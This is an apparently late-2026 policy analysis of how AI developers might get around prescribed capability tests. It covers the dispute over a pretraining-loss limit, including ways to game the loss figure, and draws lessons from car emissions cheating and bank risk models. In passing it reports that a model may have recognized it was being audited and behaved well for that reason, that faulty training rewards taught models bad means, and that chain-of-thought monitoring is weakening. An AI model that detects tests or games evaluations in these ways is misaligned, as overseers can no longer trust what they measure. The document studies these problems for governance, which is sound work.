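A prescribed capability test can refute a developer's claim that its model lacks an ability, but it doesn't test claims about safeguards or good behavior. A developer can argue from inability if its model does badly on the required test, and switch to one of those other claims if the model does well. The switch may be reasonable, but the evidence for the new argument comes from tests that the standard doesn't cover.

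The clearest documented case is Anthropic's August estimate of its own speed-up. No improvement in test methods would have settled it, because the company still had to decide whether a borderline estimate crossed the threshold. OpenAI used the same kind of discretion to reach a cautious verdict when it rated Astra High for biology on mixed scores.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some frameworks, including the European Code, now require companies to explain in their reports why they went ahead with a release. This makes an unexplained verdict harder to publish, but it doesn't help much when a company explains a wrong verdict well.

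Within companies, the people who interpret the score may also want to release the model. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A regulator in aviation or nuclear power would expect both roles to be written down.

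Fixed methods make discretion in interpreting scores easier to see, though seeing it does not itself lower the risk. If two developers report scores from the same test, and one treats 60% as dangerous while the other treats 65% as safe, a journalist can ask why. Today, because test methods differ, the second developer can reply, usually correctly, that the scores are not comparable.

### How the company words the threshold

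A developer can also keep the score the same and change the standard for judging it. It might raise the level of danger that triggers safeguards, narrow the kind of harm that counts, or choose a baseline that makes the model's contribution look smaller. Anthropic's narrower 2026 threshold for novel weapons is a documented example. But a narrower threshold can also be more accurate, and no public evidence shows that the company changed it so that a particular model would pass.

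Moonshot's principle shows what can happen when a threshold compares a model with its competitors. If Moonshot promises only that its open models will stay behind the best closed ones, it can release a model that is better at hacking each time OpenAI or Anthropic does. The threshold rises as fast as the industry advances, so a company that is never in the lead never reaches it. Moonshot has a fair point that an open model adds less danger when attackers can already use something better. But a company can monitor its closed models and update their filters, which it can't do with downloaded weights, so an open model is more useful to a criminal than a closed model with the same score.

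Rewording a threshold changes neither the model nor its score, so it improves safety only if the old wording was wrong. It is among the most visible ways for a developer to use its discretion, because frameworks are public and California requires companies to publish and justify major changes within 30 days. Outsiders have more trouble working out whether the new wording would have changed the result for the latest model, since companies rarely say.

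### Which safeguards count as enough

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and decide whether they are good enough. A required capability test does not affect that decision. Two companies could get identical scores, accept that both models are dangerous, and respond with very different levels of protection.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks tend to include promises to develop safeguards but seldom specify them in advance. They recommend pairing each capability threshold with a measurable standard for safeguards, and requiring a pause if the company can't meet it. They add that a company with no explicit limit on acceptable risk still sets an implicit one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can hardly examine that implicit limit. For the loss of human control, the frameworks mostly describe open research questions.

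A safeguard's measured strength depends on the test method, just as a capability score does. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking. If each request had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who made ten would get at least one answer about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors use and can block accounts, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. A standard that fixed the number of attempts only for capability tests would still let developers choose the number for refusal tests.

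Safeguards that pass on paper can also fail in practice. No capability test would have revealed the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Weak safeguards do not lower the capability score or the risk, but they let a company acknowledge the danger and carry on much as before. They are hard to detect unless someone tries to break them.

### Where and in what form the model comes out

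A model's risk depends partly on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch what customers do, block some of them and improve its filters. It can do very little of this after publishing the weights, as Baptista notes. A pass mark that suits a closed model may therefore be far too lenient for an open one.

Two Chinese developers have launched models through their own services first and delayed releasing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for roughly two weeks because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's tests, the model had the best score of any model on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find exploits. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro in its apps on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Such delays give defenders some time to find and fix flaws with the model before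 attackers have unrestricted copies, and give the company a chance to notice misuse. But two weeks is a short time to repair much of the world's software, and the eventual risk is almost the same as with an immediate release.

Moonshot also argues that open weights improve security because more organizations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any capable model, so a company could use it to justify nearly any open release.

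A limited release can reduce risk much more. If the floor took the form of release into account, restrictions like those OpenAI placed on Astra at launch could count as a safeguard. The company would keep some discretion over which users get wider access, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

Developers can also choose where to release a model when a rule covers only one market. Hassabis's proposal would require models to pass testing before deployment in the United States, and China's draft export controls would apply at its border. A developer could avoid the American requirement by selling elsewhere, though giving up American customers would cost it a great deal. It could also publish the weights abroad, where users in the United States might still download them. No documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows a company moving a release to escape a capability test, but no country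 yet requires a prescribed test that would give a company reason to do so.

### Ranking the moves

The ranking below assumes a standard that fixes only elicitation, tasks and scoring. The floor is meant to ensure that a dangerous model gets protection in proportion to the danger, and the moves are ranked by how much of that purpose a developer could defeat with each one. Among moves with similar effects, those that are harder to detect come first. The order is a judgment, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

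| Rank | Move | How much of the floor it could undo | Can outsiders see it? | Does it lower real risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpreting a high score as safe | All of it, for any model | Partly, if scores are public | No |
| 2 | Accepting weak safeguards | Nearly all, for models that cross the threshold | Hardly, without attempts to break them | Only as far as the safeguards work |
| 3 | Using an untested model internally | All of it for dangers that arise inside the company, little for outside misuse | Hardly | Yes for outside misuse, no for loss of control |
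| 4 | Rewording the threshold | All of it, mostly for later models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Choosing the version, the safeguard setting or the time of the test, or leaving out updates | A lot, until someone tests the model that is really in use | Partly | No |
| 6 | Choosing the form or place of release | Whatever the rule fails to cover | Yes | Sometimes, if access is limited |
| 7 | Removing hazardous training material | Little in the one measured case, and only for models near the threshold | Only if the developer publishes a comparison | Somewhat |
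| 8 | Training on tasks like the test | Little for capability tests, more for safeguard tests | Hardly | Only for requests like those it practiced |

Interpreting the results ranks first because a developer can do it for every model, after seeing the score. Rewording a threshold could have the same effect, but the company has to do it in public, and usually before it knows how the next model will perform. Weak safeguards rank just below interpretation because they matter only when a company has admitted that its model is dangerous, and that admission invites scrutiny.

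Removing training material ranks low among the ways a developer might lower its score, despite the attention Moonshot's release received. The developer can't be sure how far the score will fall, and the model may lose some coding ability the developer would like to sell. Removing the material is also one of the few options that can make the public safer.

The order would change if the standard also fixed the pass mark. Interpreting a score and rewording a threshold would drop down the list, because neither would decide whether a model had passed. Weak safeguards and internal use would move to the top, because companies that could no longer argue about the score would have more reason to use them. Removing training material would also become more attractive, since a company whose model scored just above the mark would know exactly how far the score had to fall.

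## What happened when training loss was proposed as a common limit?

No government yet prescribes a capability test, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to one. The nearest case is a two-week public argument in November and December 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a shared limit, based partly on pretraining loss. Outside researchers, and then Anthropic, pointed out how a company could stay within such a limit while its models kept getting more capable. No company has adopted the limit, so most of what follows is prediction, though some of it rests on figures that the companies had always kept secret.

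### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, which teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

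Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

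perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average is the loss, 1.15, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

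In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 40%, 47% and 48% for the correct token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

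### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's main method for checking whether a model is behaving well is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki had already written in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. He wanted companies' frameworks to grow into "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

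In November he said he expected further "transformative capabilities" once training loss reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be or whether anyone was testing for them. He therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

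The proposal did not specify a figure for the limit, the other measurements, or who would judge compliance. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate of about 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. A limit near Pachocki's window would therefore soon affect OpenAI itself, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a way of holding back rivals.

Loss has some advantages over the tests in dangerous capability assessments. It gives one number for general ability, models don't saturate it as they do a set of hacking tasks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra called it a natural metric to build limits around.

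### Why raw values can't be compared

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 100-word passage, so that the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 96 for both. Company A divides the passage into 120 tokens and company B into 160:

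| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the passage | 96 | 96 |
| Number of tokens | 120 | 160 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per word | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With a common limit of 0.70 per token, company B would have to stop and company A could continue, although their models are equally good.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raised this objection on the day the proposal came out. He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. The last row of the table shows that they were right about the arithmetic. Manheim's complaint was that a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors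 to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Anthropic's figures, published two weeks later, show that an unadjusted limit would have worked badly. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, so it would already have been far past a limit of 0.70. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own tokens, so making the two companies' curves comparable would require a shared test text as well as dividing by words. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce such a text fairly easily.

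### Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives public scores for the same models, which provide an outside check:

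| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their ability scores span 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A limit on danger needs an upper bound on capabilities. Loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", according to Kaplan, whom Faisal (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

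This was foreseeable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations has a similar weakness. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with less computation than that.

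The pattern may be weaker now than it was in 2024, because pretraining is improving quickly again. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. So there is still no stable rate for converting between loss and the index.

### Raising the loss without weakening the model

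The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. Developers usually make smaller updates to the model near the end of pretraining, and a different schedule would leave the loss higher. They could also add a second training objective, switch to one that is not next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Kaplan thinks any of these could raise the loss without hurting the model's performance after reinforcement learning. This could happen without deliberate cheating, because a developer would have less reason to avoid choices that happen to raise the loss.

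Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a cruder example. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

A less obvious version would also work. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain some rare feature, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million. This would add about 0.14 to the average loss. OpenAI's unreleased model would go from 0.732 to about 0.86, close to where GPT-4.5 was in early 2025, and customers would notice almost no difference.

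Auditors could catch a trick like this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to bring out what the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues are less sure about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming, such as a company that changes its tokens or predicts several at once for ordinary technical reasons. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible measures, although a company could trivially sabotage its result on a known text.

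Kaplan argues that a capability index is safer in this respect, because a company that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie, and auditors can more easily detect a lie. But a company can also get a lower score by testing its model lightly. Anthropic's and METR's scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same research tasks differed by a factor of two, though nobody had made the model worse or lied. Differences in testing affect even Kaplan's chart, since Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2's 179.4 are close enough that the settings could account for the gap. His argument is stronger for released models, which outsiders can retest.

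### Shifting effort to reinforcement learning

The third drawback is the most serious because it would make the limit harmful, not just possible to evade. If developers could not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning, perhaps moving some next-token prediction into that stage. He thinks this approach is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which it rewards models, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. The company links some recent misbehavior to faulty environments.

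Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same later training. The larger the pretrained model, the less misaligned behavior Anthropic's automated audit found. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for the auditors. Because the comparison varies the size of the pretrained model and not the amount of reinforcement learning, it supports the claim that large pretrained models are easier to align, but is little evidence of what very heavy reinforcement learning would do to a small one.

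OpenAI, by contrast, worries about stronger pretraining. It has found that models can do more without a chain of thought as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. The two companies therefore disagree about whether stronger pretraining or more reinforcement learning makes models harder to oversee, and neither has published an experiment that would settle the question.

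### Whether a leaky limit would still help

Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would not train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as some other ways of slowing AI development. They argued mainly that a limit on loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit is a concrete number, while someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing. They expected that outsiders would notice flagrant gaming and that developers could then amend the rule, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance.

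Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens during the delay. Researchers could keep finding better training methods and save them up. If the limit ended or a company broke it, companies could apply these methods all at once and return to near the old trend. Someone who stole the methods could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into pretraining methods. They still think a delay is worth having unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

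Larsen and colleagues respond that reinforcement learning only makes the proposal incomplete. That is true if companies would do the same amount of reinforcement learning with or without the limit, but Kaplan claims they would do more with it. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may be good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If both are right, the limit would push companies toward a route that reaches the same capability with less reliable models. The case for the limit then depends on how much slower that route would be, which nobody has measured.

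Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and judge finished models by a capability index, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How far the dispute applies to capability tests

A developer under a limit on training loss would want its model to look like a worse predictor than it is, just as a developer under a capability threshold wants its model to look less dangerous. In both cases the developer can get the lower rating through a technical choice that an auditor can't find without access to the model. Differences in tokens are easier to correct for than differences in elicitation. Dividing the loss by words instead of tokens treats every company alike, but no simple formula corrects for a prompt that suits one model and not another.

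Kaplan's first drawback mostly doesn't apply to capability tests. Testers run a hacking test, for example, on the finished model, so the score includes whatever reinforcement learning added, and a company gains nothing by moving effort from one training stage to the other. It would have to look for gaps elsewhere, such as in models it uses only internally.

A model with a higher loss can also be just as useful to an attacker, whereas one that keeps failing realistic hacking tasks despite thorough elicitation is probably less useful. Measuring loss, however, requires almost no elicitation.

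A loss test is easier to maintain. A standards body could replace the test text every month with newly written material, while AISI needed five months to build one simulated network.

Companies would also have more reason to look for a way around Pachocki's limit than around a capability threshold. A company that crosses a capability threshold usually has to add safeguards before it can sell the model, whereas crossing the loss limit would break a promise not to train such a model at all. Companies may therefore work less hard to lower a score on a biology test than the tricks critics listed in two weeks suggest.

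Kaplan could make his strongest objection only because OpenAI had published the loss for each model. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find faults in a rule that would bind them, and they could examine a draft rule on attempts, token budgets or scoring in the same way. But if the biology tasks were secret, only the few people the standards body allowed to see them could object.

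## What have fixed test methods done in car testing and banking?

Carmakers and banks have worked under common measurement rules for decades, so their records show what companies did after regulators fixed a method. In the dispute over training loss, people could only predict how companies would respond.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

For many years, the European test of fuel use was the New European Driving Cycle, a pattern of speeds that every maker's cars followed on rollers in a laboratory. Regulators last amended the pattern in the 1990s. Nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as carbon dioxide (CO2), so the test also gave each model an official CO2 figure. In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on these figures, with penalties for makers that exceeded them, which gave makers a financial reason to seek low laboratory results.

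The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, began comparing the official figures with real fuel use in 2012. In the sixth report of its main series, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They defined the gap as:

gap = (road value − official value) / official value

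It grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. One of the sources is Spritmonitor, a website where German drivers log their fuel. Applying its gaps to the European average gives these figures:

| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

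From 2008 to 2017 the official average fell by 35 grams, while the average on the road fell by 15. The limits probably made cars more efficient, but by less than half as much as the official figures implied.

The driving cycle fixed how the car moved on the rollers, but makers still controlled much of the setup. For example, they supplied the figures for the air and tire resistance that the rollers had to imitate. Independent testers who measured the resistance themselves got higher values. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to these figures, and another that attributes more than half of it to tolerances and other flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. Air conditioning also stayed off during the test. The gap rose sharply when makers redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers had the test in mind.

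A carmaker that reported realistic figures had to spend more to meet its target than one that used every flexibility in the test rules. An AI developer that tests its model thoroughly while its rivals test lightly has the same disadvantage.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Tietge and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Carmakers had met their 2015 target and did not face the next one until 2020, they may have used up the flexibilities in the test, and public scrutiny may have deterred them. If the gap stopped growing because no target was close, carmakers were adjusting their effort to how much they gained from a low test result.

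### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Carmakers could legally use most of these flexibilities. Volkswagen went further with diesel cars in the United States, where the relevant limit was on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly met the standard, except on hilly rural roads. The other two cars had passed the official test cycle in California's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometer against a limit of about 0.043. The engines were warm during the road tests, which should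 have lowered emissions. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions covered only these three vehicles.

Sixteen months later, in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had sold about 590,000 diesel cars with software that switched the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. According to the agency's explanation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized a test by checking the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The procedure was public and always the same, so engineers knew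 which conditions would indicate a test.

American enforcement was stricter than European enforcement at the time. A comparison by the ICCT (2015) shows that US regulators retested about 15% of vehicles themselves, while Europe had no such check. But retesting with the official procedure would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software would have recognized the regulator's test too. The EPA added screening for such software to its checks a week after accusing Volkswagen.

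Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion for civil claims. Penalties that large should deter evasion, but the company had sold such cars since the 2009 model year without being caught.

Other makers' cars also had high emissions on the road. The ICCT (2023) found "suspicious" NOx levels in at least 77% of the tests that governments and independent bodies had run on European diesel cars since 2016. It took these levels as a sign that the makers had probably used techniques that the EU's highest court now treats as prohibited. The ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in 2025.

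### What road tests and a new cycle changed

Europe responded by adding a NOx test on public roads, using portable instruments, alongside the laboratory test. From 2017, it also replaced the old test cycle for fuel use and CO2 with the more realistic Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure.

The road test shows what a better method can do without a stricter limit. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer both before and after the change, and the road test allowed more than that. According to the ICCT (2016), new models could emit up to 2.1 times the limit (168 milligrams) on the road from September 2017, falling to 1.5 times (120 milligrams) by January 2020.

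Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, measured the result by driving behind cars in Slovenia and sampling their exhaust in 2011, 2017 and 2023. Median NOx emissions from diesel cars approved with the road test were 86% lower than from those approved just before it. Tightening the limits had achieved much less before then, with the median for all diesel cars falling only from 15.4 to 12.6 grams per kilogram of fuel between 2011 and 2017. The cleanest quarter of diesel cars had improved as the limits tightened, but the dirtiest quarter hardly changed until the road test was introduced.

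The samples were small, with 122 diesel vehicles in 2023, and each chase lasted about a minute and a half. The scandal may also have made companies more careful. But remote measurements from across Europe support the main finding. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that NOx from new diesel cars rose for a long time while the limits tightened, and that road tests finally brought emissions into line with the requirements.

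Some cheating has since moved from makers to owners. Modern diesel engines need a fluid to clean their exhaust, and the fluid costs up to €2,700 a year for a heavy truck. Some owners fit a device that sends false signals so that the vehicle runs without the fluid.

The new laboratory cycle for fuel use helped less. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that record their fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analyzed the meter data from about 8 million cars. Ordinary and hybrid cars registered in 2021 emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. That is about half the gap at the end of the old cycle, though the old and new gaps come from different kinds of data. Drivers' reports to Spritmonitor, which cover both periods, show a gap of only 11 to 12% under the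 new cycle.

Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel, now have a far larger gap. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes that drivers use the battery much more than they do. A company can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, without tampering with a test.

From 2018 to 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, while the estimated average on the road fell by 15%. Electric cars account for nearly all of the improvement on the road. Among other cars, the official average fell by 16% and the road average by 1%. The regulation still reduced emissions by giving makers a reason to sell electric cars, but the fixed test had almost stopped measuring progress in engines.

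Changing the test method also gave carmakers a way to game the targets. The EU set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from results under the new cycle, so a carmaker could gain from high initial results. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that raising the initial results by 10 grams per kilometer would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025.

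### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. It has no legal power, but buyers read the ratings and carmakers advertise them.

The first crash test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in 1995, sent a car at 40 miles per hour into a barrier covering 40% of its front. Carmakers improved their designs until almost every model earned the top rating, "good". According to the IIHS account of its tests, the institute then looked at how people in good-rated cars were still dying, and in 2012 it introduced a harder test. In this small-overlap test, only 25% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the driver's side, as when a corner of the car strikes a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that absorbs a frontal crash.

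The IIHS (2017) reports that most models did badly at first. By 2016, 13 automakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

The institute always ran the test on the driver's side. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, describe the experiment, and IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

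| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, parts of the car pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and a pillar tore off. Engineers could see different structures on the two sides of both cars after removing the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but protected the passenger much less than the driver, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, which an inspector could not have seen.

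The makers had broken no rule, and the institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. They also had little reason to do more, because no other organization ran a small-overlap test. In the older 40% test, the RAV4 and the CR-V did equally well on both sides. Makers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car.

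The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round, according to IIHS's *On the right side* (2017), though airbag protection was inconsistent.

The fixed test still made cars safer overall. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared driver death rates, controlling for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash, drivers of acceptable vehicles were 11% less likely, and drivers of marginal vehicles were 5% less likely, though the last difference could be due to chance. Passengers gained less than they could have until the institute tested their side too, but nothing in these results suggests that they lost protection.

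### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standards, which countries then put into law. Its basic rule is:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

In the simpler version, called the standardized approach, regulators set the risk weights. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100%, whether the company is sound or struggling. A bank therefore holds the same capital against a loan to either company, and has a reason to make the riskier loan because it pays more interest.

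To fix this, the committee in 2004 allowed banks to use their own models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a common formula converts it into a risk weight. The formula is the same for everyone, but the bank supplies the number that matters most. For a typical loan of €100 million to a company, the formula gives:

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Required capital |
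|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.3% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | 105.6% | €8.4 million |

A bank that reports a 0.5% probability of default for a borrower whose true probability is 1% holds a quarter less capital than the true figure would require. If the true probability is 1.5%, reporting 0.5% lets it hold a third less.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found errors of about this size. German banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. The banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, when the same company had loans under both systems in the same year, the loans under the banks' own models had lower reported default probabilities and risk weights but higher interest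 rates.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported, though the rates could instead reflect something else, such as greater pricing power at the large banks that used models. Still, this is better evidence of intent than anything public about AI testing, because a bank has to price the risk it reports. AI developers don't set an equivalent price, although their internal estimates can sometimes reveal a similar difference, as Anthropic's did in August.

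*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, compares American banks' risk estimates for the same borrower when several banks lend to it together. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, even after accounting for lasting differences between banks. Honest disagreement over a borrower's risk would not produce that pattern, since a bank's shortage of capital doesn't affect whether its borrower will default.

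Models were expensive to build and get approved, so mainly large banks adopted them. These banks expanded their lending, partly by taking business from smaller banks. Behn and colleagues concluded that the reform had made banks' lending riskier, the opposite of its purpose. Banks hold much more capital today than before the 2008 financial crisis, but that is largely because regulators later raised the requirements.

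In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own model. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets (each loan multiplied by its risk weight) with its model and again with the standardized approach. It must then use at least 72.5% of the standardized total:

required total = the larger of the model's total and 0.725 × the standardized total

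Suppose a bank's standardized total is €100 billion:

| Total from the bank's model | Total the bank must use | Required capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| €90 billion | €90 billion | €7.2 billion |
| €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €50 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €30 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

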